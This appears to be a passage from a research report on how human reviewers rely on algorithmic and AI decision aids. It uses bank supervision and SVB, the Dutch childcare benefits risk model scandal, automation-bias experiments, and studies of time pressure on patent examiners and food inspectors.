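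Correia and colleagues suggest that examiners may neglect the risk in good times, as investors do, or may find it politically difficult to restrain a bank that seems to be thriving. If politics is the reason, a better early-warning model might change little, because examiners would have the same motive to override its warnings during a boom.

Examiners help to keep the model's data accurate, so its good performance does not mean that it could replace them. Banks often correct their Call Reports after an examination. In the year before failure, a bank had about a 30% chance of revising its capital downwards in the quarter after an examination. The model did almost as well with the original figures as with the corrected ones, but banks prepared the original figures knowing that examiners would come. Without examinations, the figures might be much less reliable.

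*Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) studies what examiners contribute to ratings, using 25,245 examinations of US bank holding companies, the firms that own banks. A model based on earlier ratings, financial data and market data explained 70–80% of the variation in ratings. When examiners worked on-site, their ratings differed slightly more from the model's predictions, by 0.027 of a grade, mostly at privately held companies, which outsiders know less about. Ratings by examiners based more than 50 miles away were 0.033 of a grade closer to the predictions. This fits the idea that examiners depart from the model when they learn something its data lack.

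Agarwal and colleagues provide evidence that many departures from the model are informative, though a departure could also be a mistake. They studied 13,020 examinations and isolated the part of each rating that the bank's financial data could not explain. When that part was harsher, more of the bank's existing loans went bad in the following quarter. The bank had made those loans before the examination, so the rating is unlikely to have caused the losses.

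Examiners' judgement was also inconsistent. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 4.2% of banks that deserve a rating of 2 receive a 3 or worse because of which examiner they are assigned. This rises to 13.7% when the examiner is among the strictest quarter of examiners. Examiners who departed most from the data predicted trouble no better than those who departed least. More experienced examiners, if anything, departed further.

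The revised paper, *Weighted Noise* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024), reports that machine-learning models beat examiners' ratings on narrow forecasting tasks but do not reproduce the ratings themselves. Examiners may therefore be wiser to rely on a model's forecast of overdue loans than on its assessment of a bank's managers. The first version avoided a comparison with advanced AI because the researchers expected rapid progress to make the result out of date.

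### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023 after higher interest rates reduced the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Agarwal and colleagues report that examiners had given it a 3 for management, which pulled its overall rating down to 3, but a 2 for everything else. That includes liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, the two areas most directly involved in its collapse. (Correia and colleagues give the overall rating as 2, possibly because they refer to an earlier date.)

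The SVB case complicates the argument for limiting examiners' discretion. Management is one of the most subjective parts of the overall rating, yet examiners give it about half the weight on average. Agarwal and colleagues tested a formula that cut this to 29%. Across thousands of banks, it predicted changes in loan performance slightly better than the real ratings did. Applied to SVB's ratings, however, the formula gives 2.29, which rounds to a satisfactory 2 and would have removed the warning about the bank.

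American Banker's *Examiner discretion takes center stage in CAMELS debate* describes a similar disagreement among policy experts. One side argues that bad management will show up in measurable ways elsewhere in the examination. The other replies that it may be too late to act once bad management affects the balance sheet.

The Federal Reserve concluded in its 2023 review of its own supervision that supervisors had not fully appreciated SVB's vulnerabilities, and that when they did find weaknesses, they did not do enough to make the bank fix them quickly. A better early-warning model might have helped with the vulnerabilities they underestimated, but it would have done little about the weaknesses they had already identified, because the failure there was in escalating them.

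Supervisors can be slow to escalate at other banks too. More than 80% of the banks that failed between 2000 and 2023 had faced some public enforcement action, but only about 25% had faced Prompt Corrective Action, the most drastic kind. Prompt Corrective Action depends on how far a bank's capital has fallen, and Correia and colleagues found that most failing banks crossed the critical threshold only in their last few months. An AI warning two years earlier would not have met that legal test, so examiners could have acted on it only at their discretion.

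Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged US regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the bar for issuing and escalating criticism of banks. If those policies discourage examiners from acting on what they find, a count of ignored AI warnings would overstate examiners' aversion to the software.

### How to test reliance on warnings

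None of these rating studies shows how examiners respond to an AI warning. Researchers built the models afterwards from old data, and the examiners never saw the predictions, so their ratings cannot be treated as overriding or deferring to the model. A rating may match a prediction because both were based on the same figures.

A direct test would vary the warning and keep the bank the same. An agency could give working examiners old files on banks whose later fate it knows, remove the names, and assign each examiner at random to see a warning, a clean result or no AI output at all. As with planted errors in other AI output, some of the results would be wrong on purpose:

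| Bank in the file | AI warning shown | AI result shows no concern | No AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later failed | Do examiners dismiss a correct warning? | Do they miss the problem? | How many find it unaided? |
| Stayed sound | Do they adopt a false warning? | Do they accept a correct result? | How many criticise it anyway? |

The examiners without AI output are essential because they provide the baseline. Suppose 60% of them rate a failing bank 3 or worse, compared with 40% of those who see a clean AI result. The false reassurance would then have caused a third of the examiners who would otherwise have found the problem to miss it. The agency should also record which loan files each examiner opens, to see whether a clean result makes them search less. It should ask what action they would take, to identify examiners who recognise the danger but fail to escalate it, recommending only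 an informal promise.

A trial in live examinations would be more realistic, but too few banks fail for failures to be its main outcome. The agency could instead withhold the model's score until the examiner has entered a provisional rating, then measure how far the final rating moves. This would approximate a weight of advice for real decisions, but it might understate normal reliance because the provisional rating could anchor examiners.

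## Dutch tax officials and the childcare benefits risk model

The Dutch tax administration falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It used a risk score to select some of the applications that its officials examined. The score discriminated against parents who were not Dutch, and it delayed some payments. There is little evidence that officials followed the score against what they found in the file, although the scandal is a popular example of officials trusting a biased algorithm. The worst harm came when the administration made parents repay the whole benefit over a small error.

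### From application to manual check

About 583,000 Dutch households received childcare benefit in 2020. The benefits office pays it in advance and settles the correct amount later. This gets money to parents quickly, but it exposes the office to fraud and parents to large repayments.

*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives the most detailed account of the risk model. When a parent applied, a computer calculated the benefit and drafted a decision. Once a month the system turned these drafts into formal decisions, except for a small number that it held back for an official to check.

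From 2013 the office used its risk classification model to help choose which drafts to hold back. Staff trained the model on correct and incorrect past applications. It gave each new or amended application points on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare, and converted the total to a score from 0 to 1. A higher score meant that the application more closely resembled past incorrect ones. Officials checked the 100 highest-scoring applications, apparently each month. The office also told the national ombudsman that officials in principle checked every application above 0.8, plus the highest-scoring ones below that.

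Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls the model a black box. It was one for the officials who handled the cases, but not for everyone in the office, because each round of training produced a scorecard that listed the indicators and their points. The office gave eight of these scorecards to the data protection authority. It did not show officials which indicators had raised a family's score, although it could have.

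### What the official saw

An official who opened a flagged application knew that the system had picked it but not why. The official could look at the information the parent had entered, phone them, ask for documents or invite them to the office. If everything was in order, the official released the application and the parent received the benefit with any arrears.

Officials could therefore check whether a family was entitled to the benefit, but not whether the model had flagged the family for a good reason. Suppose it flagged a mother partly because her child's nursery was 60 kilometres from home. She could have explained that she worked next door to the nursery, but the official had no reason to ask about it and could only look for anything that might be wrong.

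Parents knew even less. Amnesty International reports that when they asked what was incorrect or which document was missing, the tax administration often did not answer. Parents who don't know what an official doubts can't easily send the right evidence.

European data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, but Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that this restriction did not cover the risk model, because an employee manually reviewed the applications it selected. This is close to Green's worry about human oversight, since the review removed a legal protection even though the employee could not see how the model had reached its score.

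### Nationality as a risk factor

One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. The director of the benefits office told the authority that not being Dutch raised the risk score but could not produce a high score by itself. On a scorecard from May 2018, the indicator's two possible values were worth 8 points and −1 point. The effect of this nine-point difference depended on the points for the other indicators.

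The authority could confirm from documents that the model used the indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax administration said the model had used it since 2013. The office dropped the indicator after retraining showed that it no longer helped predict incorrect applications, and might well have kept it otherwise.

Nationality was also a crude guide to who could claim. A French parent registered with a Dutch municipality could qualify, as could a parent from outside Europe with a valid residence permit. The model gave such parents the same extra points as someone with no right to the benefit. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens noted that combining nationality with registration or residence status would have been more accurate. It judged the model's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior finance minister, later reminded parliament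 of having accepted the authority's conclusions. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reports that the authority fined the finance minister €2.75m over the office's handling of nationality data.

The authority found that the risk model never used dual nationality. It treated a parent with Dutch and Moroccan passports as Dutch. Staff did look up second nationalities, but in a separate kind of investigation. Accounts of the scandal often get this wrong. For example, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) draws on press reports to describe the victims as people whom officials singled out, after an algorithmic prediction, for their ethnic origin or dual nationality.

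### Repaying a year's benefit over a small error

The all-or-nothing rule did much more damage than a delayed payment. According to Amnesty International, the office could reclaim all the benefit a family had received and stop future payments because of a missing signature on the childcare contract, or because the parents had paid their own share of the costs late or incompletely.

The all-or-nothing rule left the families least able to repay with the largest debts, because low-income families could receive 96% of their childcare costs. At that rate, a family with costs of €15,000 received €14,400 and had to pay €600 itself. If it paid only €500, it could have to repay the full €14,400. A high-income family with the same costs received a third of them, so the same mistake would leave it owing about €5,000.

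Parents could usually repay such a debt in instalments, but another rule took this option away from some of them. If the office had labelled a parent a fraudster and wanted more than €3,000 back, it automatically added a label of "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which ruled out instalments, without checking whether the label was true. Some families lost their homes because they could no longer pay the rent or mortgage, and others broke up under the strain.

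Politicians had been demanding a tougher approach to benefit fraud since 2011. The pressure grew after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. The tax administration also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for its new detection methods. Amnesty argues that this requirement encouraged the administration to reclaim as much as possible, whether or not the accusations were correct.

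Parents who appealed got little help from the courts. The parliamentary inquiry report *Unprecedented Injustice* (December 2020) criticised the administrative courts for upholding the all-or-nothing rule for years, although the law did not require it. Until the highest administrative court changed its position in October 2019, an official who thought it unfair to reclaim a whole year's benefit over one signature would have found no support in the case law.

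The government resigned in January 2021. By June, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 in compensation. Amnesty noted that nobody knew the exact number affected.

### Investigations that began with a tip

Many parents came under suspicion because of their childcare provider. In 2013 the tax administration set up a team to pursue organised fraud, often by childcare agencies. An investigation usually began with a tip from the police, a health service or another tax department, for example about a childminder whose recorded hours were inconsistent. Staff then pulled data on the parents who used that provider, including their nationalities. The tax administration said a group with a shared background could be a sign of organised abuse. In 2017 the national ombudsman concluded that the tax office had been disproportionately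 harsh with 232 families in one such investigation.

In early 2014 staff twice searched by nationality alone. One search followed a tip about false deductions for charitable gifts in the tax returns of 120 to 150 people, which investigators had linked to a Ghanaian organisation in Amsterdam. Staff retrieved data on all 6,047 Ghanaian nationals who had applied for childcare benefit since the start of 2013. Their own analysis found no clear link between nationality and abuse. The other search came after two identity numbers from an old fraud case became active again. Staff retrieved data on 363 Bulgarian applicants, rated 246 of them as risky and decided to send those applicants letters.

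Staff chose which cases to investigate. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that they sometimes looked up the risk scores of the parents involved to see whether many were high. The tax administration said it did not use the model to select the cases. If so, a score could strengthen a suspicion staff already had, but it did not start the investigation.

### Which harms came from the score

If the model selected 100 applications a month, it would have sent officials 7,200 from 2013 to 2018. Even if officials had wronged all those families, they would make up about a sixth of the 42,000 parents who had come forward by mid-2021. The model may have selected more applications if many scored above 0.8, but it still seems unlikely that it picked out most of the scandal's victims.

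| Harm | Connection to the risk score |
|---|---|
| Late payment and demands for documents | Direct, for the families the model selected |
| A greater chance of such a check for non-Dutch parents | Direct, from at least March 2016 to October 2018 |
| Repayment of the whole benefit | Indirect: the score exposed some families to a check, but the rule set the penalty |
| No repayment in instalments | Mainly the automatic €3,000 rule |
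| Investigation of a childcare provider's customers | Slight: staff started from tips and only sometimes looked up scores |
| Debt, eviction and family breakdown | Indirect: these mostly followed from the repayments |

Amnesty makes a similar distinction, calling the model a "small but important" part of the scandal without claiming that discrimination caused all the harm.

The model's part, though small, could still be decisive for a particular family. Some parents with a missing signature would never have had an official look at their file, or suffered what followed, if the model had not flagged them. Even for these parents, a milder rule would have prevented most of the damage.

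### Testing the claim of automation bias

To show that an official made a commission error, one would need to establish that the score was wrong about the family, that the official had or could easily get evidence against the score, and that the official followed it anyway.

It is hard to say when the score was wrong, because a score of 0.9 meant that an application resembled past incorrect ones, not that the parent had committed fraud. If an application lacked a signature, for example, the model had correctly predicted an error, and the injustice was the penalty. The score misled officials only about families whose applications were in order, and nobody has published a count of those families.

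Officials could ask parents for contracts and proof of payment, and they usually did, which is almost the opposite of what automation bias predicts. However, parents who never learned what the office doubted may have sent the wrong papers, so the evidence that would have cleared them did not always reach the official.

The record is weakest on whether officials followed the score. Judging that requires knowing how many flagged applications they approved and how they treated similar applications that the model had not flagged. Without those figures, it is unclear whether officials cleared most of the flagged families or hardly any. The treatment of the 232 families suggests that officials could be just as harsh when the suspicion came from a tip rather than the model.

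The score may also have changed how officials read the files. An official who knows only that a family received a high risk score may read a gap in the paperwork as a sign of fraud instead of an oversight. The official would also rarely discover that the score was misleading, because a year of a family's childcare papers is likely to contain some slip, and under such strict rules that slip would seem to confirm the score. The office could then have used the case to train the model as another example of an incorrect application. This effect is plausible, but showing it would require giving officials the same file with and without a high score.

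Automation bias may have affected individual cases, but this is unproven, and the rules explain the scandal better. An official who ignored the risk score and read every document would still have had to reclaim €14,400 over a missing €100.

### Warnings that changed meaning between offices

Safety engineers often look for the causes of accidents in how the parts of a system interact, rather than in one faulty part or careless person. In *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe apply this approach to the Dutch tax administration and identify three problems with its controls.

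Several divisions, each with its own standards, could enter and change warnings in a central database. Caseworkers who opened a warning could not tell who had recorded it, who had changed it or whether anyone had acted on it. They therefore had no good way to judge how much weight to give it.

The tax administration also kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. When it received a new warning about someone on the list, a risk model flagged the warning and sent it to a caseworker. People stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years. Until 2019 the administration used data from the list to train and test its risk models, so earlier suspicions could lead to further ones.

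Suppose there are 1,000 people on the list and 1,000 similar people off it, and 10% of each group make an error. Officials check 500 of the people on the list and find 50 errors, but check only 50 of the others and find five. If the model treats unchecked cases as correct, it will learn that people on the list are ten times as likely to make errors, when the real risk is the same. Each official in this example has judged every case correctly. (Enbergs and colleagues describe several risk models, so the childcare score may not have been part of this loop.)

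The remaining problem comes closest to overreliance. The system had a checkbox labelled "1x1", which marked people whose cases needed further assessment. Staff at the debt collection centre had been misinformed about it and believed that a tick meant proven fraud, and therefore that these people had no right to a personal payment plan. They accepted the tick without checking it, but they had misunderstood its meaning rather than overestimated its accuracy. Warning them about automation bias would probably have helped little, but a note beside the box saying that nobody had assessed the case yet might have spared some families this mistake.

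Enbergs and colleagues don't estimate how many families each problem affected, so their analysis can't show which mattered most. It does show how a weak suspicion can become an accusation as it passes from one office to the next, even if nobody trusts a computer over the evidence.

### Do people follow a score more readily when it fits a stereotype?

Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or prior belief. For example, an official might distrust algorithms in general but believe one that gives a bad score to a member of a distrusted minority. This would be particularly harmful with a model like the Dutch one, because officials would be least likely to correct unfair scores.

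Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias and selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants played members of a school board who had to decide which of three new teachers to let go. Each teacher had a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

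The teacher with the lowest score was never the one with the worst written evaluation. To follow the score, participants had to dismiss someone whom the personnel officer had rated above a colleague. Few did:

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Study 2: 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Study 3: 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

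The small differences among citizens could easily be due to chance, but the civil servants were clearly less willing to follow the algorithm. They took part in February 2021, just after the government resigned, and a third of them mentioned the benefits scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. The 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms showed no clear difference between the two sources. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc reasonably conclude that the scandal had made civil servants wary.

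In the second and third studies, the teacher with the lowest score had a typical Dutch surname for some participants and a Moroccan one, El Amrani, for others. These are the shares of participants of Dutch descent who dismissed that teacher:

| Participants | Algorithm, Dutch name | Algorithm, Moroccan name | Consultants, Dutch name | Consultants, Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 792 citizens | 10.6% | 11.6% | 6.2% | 12.9% |
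| 1,203 civil servants | 5.9% | 2.7% | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Across both sources, citizens followed the low score 12.3% of the time for the Moroccan name and 8.6% for the Dutch name. This difference is the study's evidence of selective adherence, and it is fairly weak, with a p-value of 0.04 on a one-sided test and 0.08 on the more usual two-sided test. Almost all of the difference came from participants who thought consultants had produced the scores. Among those who thought an algorithm had, the gap was one percentage point. The study is too small to show that algorithms reduce the bias, but it offers little direct evidence that people follow algorithms selectively.

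Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite more direct evidence from American research. In Kentucky, judges were more likely to accept a low risk score for a white defendant and to override a similar score for a Black one. In experiments by Green and Chen, members of the public gave more weight to an algorithm when it rated a Black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk.

The civil servants were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name, the reverse of what selective adherence predicts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. The civil servants may also have wanted to look fair, especially because the invitation came from a panel with links to the government. Either way, a survey taken within weeks of a national scandal doesn't show how officials behaved before it or will behave once people have forgotten it.

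### Why equal adherence can still do harm

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc define automation bias as following an algorithm more than one follows a human expert, and they found none. But under that definition, people who accepted every mistake from both sources would show no bias either. The experiment also had no right answer against which to judge participants' decisions. If the scores were 95% accurate, most participants may have been wrong to ignore them.

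The test also leaves out how an algorithm distributes its mistakes between groups. A biased model might wrongly flag 100 parents in a group of honest Dutch parents and 200 in an equally large group of honest non-Dutch parents. If officials followed 10% of the wrong flags in each group, they would wrong 10 Dutch parents and 20 non-Dutch parents. The officials would have treated flagged parents in both groups alike, but non-Dutch parents would still be wronged twice as often. If officials also followed the model selectively, at the rates the citizens showed for Dutch and Moroccan names, they would wrong about 9 Dutch parents and 25 non-Dutch parents.

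Participants in the experiment saw the contrary evidence on the same screen as the score, and nobody was harmed while they decided. Dutch officials often had to write to the family for evidence, and the benefit could stop while they waited for a reply. In a system like that, all 300 of these parents might have had to wait for their money, including the 270 whose officials later disregarded the score.

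## Production quotas, time pressure and the cost of checking

Every check takes time that a reviewer could spend on the next file, so accepting AI output unchecked can make sense for the reviewer even when it is bad for the public. Field studies of patent examiners and food inspectors suggest that they scrutinize less when time is short, and in most experiments people rely more on AI advice when rushed. AI could worsen or relieve this time pressure, depending on whether reviewers keep the time it saves.

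### When a check is worth the reviewer's time

Spatola's argument that deference can be rational is easy to put into a formula. A reviewer gains from checking a finding only if

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the finding is wrong, d is the chance that a check reveals the error, L is the loss the reviewer bears if a wrong finding gets through, and c is the time the check takes. L and c are both in minutes, so L might be the time it takes to answer a complaint and redo the file.

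Suppose 2% of a tool's findings are wrong, a check catches 80% of errors, and a missed error loses the reviewer 300 minutes. A check then saves the reviewer an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 300 = 4.8 minutes, so the reviewer will skip it if it takes 20. But if the same error harms the public by the equivalent of 3,000 minutes, the check is worth 48 minutes to the public and someone should do it. Telling this reviewer that the tool makes mistakes would not change the decision, because the calculation already includes the 2% error rate.

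With the other numbers unchanged, a better tool can let more errors through:

| Share of findings that are wrong | Value of a check to the reviewer | Does the reviewer do a 20-minute check? | Errors that get through, per 100 findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 minutes | Yes | 2 |
| 5% | 12 minutes | No | 5 |
| 2% | 4.8 minutes | No | 2 |

When the tool's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, checking is no longer worthwhile, and missed errors rise from two to five per 100 findings. The error rate has to fall to 2% before the public is as well off as it was at 10%, although the office saves 2,000 minutes per 100 findings by not checking.

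A quota discourages checking, because a reviewer who spends 20 minutes on a check also falls 20 minutes behind target. The effort of supplying a correction discourages checking too, as in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues.

Real reviewers can also vary how closely they check. If a figure looks odd and has a 30% chance of being wrong, the 20-minute check is worth 72 minutes. A two-minute glance that reveals 40% of errors is worth 2.4 minutes even at the usual 2% chance of error. A sensible reviewer might therefore glance at everything and investigate only what looks strange. This would catch wrong digits but miss misapplied rules.

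The formula doesn't explain why people ignore evidence that costs almost nothing to see, as the students in the flight simulation did.

### Fewer hours for each patent application

The best field evidence on time pressure comes from American patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application as they rise through the pay grades. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed about 9,000 examiners through their promotions to see what happens when the same person has less time. Their data covered 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 and decided by July 2012.

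US law presumes that an application deserves a patent unless the examiner gives written reasons for refusing it, and a grant needs almost no justification. An examiner who runs out of time before finding a ground for rejection is therefore supposed to grant the patent.

This table gives the hours for a simple field (compound tools) and a complex one (inventions in artificial intelligence), and the rise in the examiner's grant rate since grade 7:

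| Grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate | Rise after adjusting for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| 11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 points | 4.9 points |
| 13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 points | 6.6 points |
| 14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 points | 10.3 points |

Examiners also seem to have searched less. Between grades 7 and 14, the share of a patent's cited documents that came from the examiner instead of the applicant fell by 5.1 percentage points, or 2.0 after adjusting for experience. This is a crude measure, partly because it covers only successful applications. Rejections for obviousness, which take especially long, also became a smaller share of all rejections.

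To test whether the extra patents were good, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices spend more on each application. Inventions that US examiners approved at grade 14 were seven percentage points less likely to be patented at both foreign offices than those approved at grade 7.

Promotion towards the top of the scale changes supervision as well as hours. Supervisors stop reviewing some of an examiner's decisions, which might lead the examiner to grant more. But grant rates jumped at each promotion, including earlier ones that brought no formal change in supervision, and eventually fell again as examiners stayed in the same grade. Lax supervision alone would produce this pattern only if supervisors relaxed at each promotion and then slowly became stricter. Informal changes in supervision may still explain part of the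 rise.

The researchers later argued for giving examiners more time. They estimated that doubling examination time would lower the grant rate by 19 percentage points, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019). In *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, they concluded that the extra examination would cost far less than society loses while waiting for courts to invalidate bad patents. IPWatchdog strongly disputes that bad patents are a serious problem. If the researchers are right, the public's loss is much larger than the examiner's.

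### The count system

The patent office enforces these hours through a quota. Examiners earn credits called counts. A normal application earns two, with the largest share for the first decision on its merits. The office converts counts into hours using a standard allowance for the technology, adjusted for the examiner's grade, then divides the hours earned by the hours spent examining. In an example from USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025), an examiner who earns 72.7 hours of credit in 69 hours of examining scores 105%.

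In October 2025 the office changed the rules for the new fiscal year:

| Rule | Fiscal year 2025 | Fiscal year 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output needed for a "fully successful" rating | 95% | 100% |
| Weight of production in the overall rating | 30% | 40% |
| Weight of quality in the overall rating | 30% | 40% |
| In-depth reviews by a supervisor, per examiner per quarter | At least 2 | At least 4 |
| Counts for an application with claims that another country's office found allowable | 2 | 1.5 |

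When the USPTO raised the minimum for a "fully successful" rating, an examiner who produced 97% of the target dropped to "marginal" without working any differently. The higher minimum removed about an hour from an application with a standard allowance of 19 hours. JD Supra's *2025 USPTO Recap* (2025) notes that pay did not rise to match. *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners’ quality concerns grow* (Robertson, 2025) reports that some examiners predicted quality would slip.

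The office raised both sides of the formula. A higher target leaves examiners less time to spare for checking, but more reviews make it more likely that a missed document will count against them. Supervisors also began a shorter review of every first decision by senior examiners, the group with the fewest hours per application. Whether examiners check more or less depends on how many bad searches the reviews detect.

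### Food inspectors late in the day

Inspectors can run short of time even without a quota. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2020) studied 12,017 food-safety inspections in Alaska and two American counties. The inspectors had no explicit targets, according to an earlier draft, *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (2017). The researchers compared visits by the same inspector to the same establishment, so the results are unlikely to come from inspectors leaving the cleanest kitchens until last.

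Inspectors cited 3.73% fewer violations in their next inspection for each hour they had already spent inspecting that day. At that rate, an inspector would cite about 14% fewer after four hours of inspecting than at the start of the day. Inspectors also cited 5.0% fewer violations in inspections that might run past their usual finishing time.

The details suggest two causes. As the day went on, inspectors made shorter visits and cited fewer violations per hour on site, which looks like tiredness. When a visit risked making them finish work late, they completed it 4.3% faster but cited violations at about the same pace, which looks more like wanting to go home. Ibanez and Toffel found that inspectors cited 6.29% fewer minor violations on these visits, with no clear drop in the critical violations that lead more directly to illness. Inspectors short of time apparently skipped the least important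 checks, as the formula predicts.

The inspectors also cited about 1.7% more violations for each violation they had found at the previous establishment. Finding problems may make inspectors expect more of them, and so see the next check as more worthwhile. An AI tool that is nearly always right would have the opposite effect.

### Time limits and wrong AI advice

Experiments can test more directly whether people short of time follow wrong AI advice. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) asked 47 people recruited online to predict whether students would pass a course. Participants practised on 15 cases, then saw an AI prediction with each of 36 new ones. In eight of those, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction, creating an error that participants should have been able to question. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case.

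Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other cases they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time, whatever the time limit, so the extra time did not just make them more likely to disagree in general. The sample is small, and the true gain from the 15 extra seconds could plausibly be between about 2 and 27 percentage points.

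The researchers attribute this to anchoring, in which people start from the AI's answer and adjust away from it until they reach something plausible. Adjusting takes effort, so stopping early can be a reasonable trade of accuracy for time. But participants could not move on until the time ran out, so stopping early saved them no time. A patent examiner with a spare hour can start another application, so longer allowances may produce less extra checking at work than in the experiment. Even with 25 seconds, participants followed wrong advice a third of the time.

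Overreliance can rise sharply while accuracy barely changes. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave 316 people 20 minutes of logic puzzles about which medicine to give sick aliens. Some of them saw timers that pressed them to hurry:

| Help from the AI | Accuracy, no timers | Accuracy, timers | Overreliance, no timers | Overreliance, timers |
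|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 51% | – | – |
| Advice shown first | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| Advice shown after the person's own answer | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

The timers cut the average time per puzzle from 76 seconds to 41 when advice was shown first. At those rates, a person would finish about 29 puzzles in the session instead of 16, and get about eight wrong instead of four. A manager who counted only finished puzzles would miss the extra errors. People without AI lost far more accuracy when they hurried, so taking the tool away from a rushed office could make its decisions worse.

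In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, the same people worked with and without timers, and the timers did not significantly increase overreliance. Participants who had worked with a timer kept working at the same pace without it. If reviewers form the same habit, they may not start checking more until some time after their office relaxes its quota.

The effect of time pressure on specialists is less clear. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI estimate. In 7% of the AI-assisted assessments, wrong advice turned a correct answer into a wrong one. A time limit did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), apparently based on the same experiment, reports average reliance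 on advice of 0.49 without a time limit and 0.55 with one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Other results are mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied on automation more under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people under time pressure made poorer use of both right and wrong advice. People who stood to lose pay spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the advice, as one would expect when they had more to lose, but they did not use the advice better. Spending longer on a check does not always make it more likely to reveal an error.

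### Applying the older studies to AI

None of the field evidence from patent examiners or food inspectors involves AI. Applying it to AI tools requires assuming that accepting the tool's output is the quickest option. That assumption seems safe for an examiner whose AI search finds no close prior art, because granting the patent was already quicker. It is less safe for a tax official whose tool reports an underpayment. Acting on that report may mean writing a decision and defending it on appeal, so a rushed official may drop the case even when the tool is right. The same quota could therefore produce overreliance in one office and underreliance in another.

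The argument also depends on checking taking about as long with the tool as without it. If the tool links each finding to the exact page that supports it, a 20-minute check might take four minutes. At 4.8 minutes, the check in the earlier example would then be worth the reviewer's time, even with the same quota and penalty for mistakes.

### Who gets the time that AI saves

A tool that speeds up searching could also leave more time for checking. Suppose an examiner has 20 hours for an application and spends eight of them searching, and AI cuts the search to five hours. The examiner can use the three hours saved to read documents that the AI ranked low, unless the office cuts the allowance to 17 hours.

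The patent office's history gives some support to the optimistic view. Frakes and Wasserman report that the time allotted per application had stayed largely the same since 1976, apart from two extra hours added in 2010. Computers transformed searching over those decades, and the office did not cut the allotted time in response, although examiners also had many more documents to search. Within a grade, where their hours per application stayed fixed, examiners made more obviousness rejections as they gained experience. They had probably become faster and seem to have put the time saved into scrutiny.

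More recent evidence points the other way. In its 2026 rules, the office cut the credit by a quarter for applications that another country's office had already found allowable, to match the workload. These applications make up less than 2% of filings, but the office could apply the same reasoning to any application that arrives with an AI search attached. In Choi and Xie's study, accountants who used AI supported more clients each week, so some of the time it saved may have gone to the extra clients.

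No document described here shows the patent office raising quotas because AI saves examiners time. The office's presentation of the 2026 rules does not give AI as a reason for them. In the USPTO's April 2026 announcement, *USPTO turns the corner on unexamined patent application backlog reduction*, Squires mentioned new AI tools for examiners as one reason for optimism about the backlog, but did not link them to individual targets. Still, an office under pressure to clear a backlog has an obvious reason to use any hours its examiners save to examine more applications.

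Leaving the quota unchanged might not be enough either. If finishing another application brings the reviewer a better rating, a check worth 4.8 minutes to them is still a poor use of 20 spare minutes.

Researchers could partly answer this by repeating Frakes and Wasserman's analysis for the years since AI search arrived. If the tools save examiners enough time, promotions should raise grant rates by less than they used to, and patents granted after a promotion should do no worse in Europe and Japan. If examiners respond to shorter hours by stopping at the AI's results, those patents should do worse abroad, and search records should contain fewer searches beyond the AI's list.

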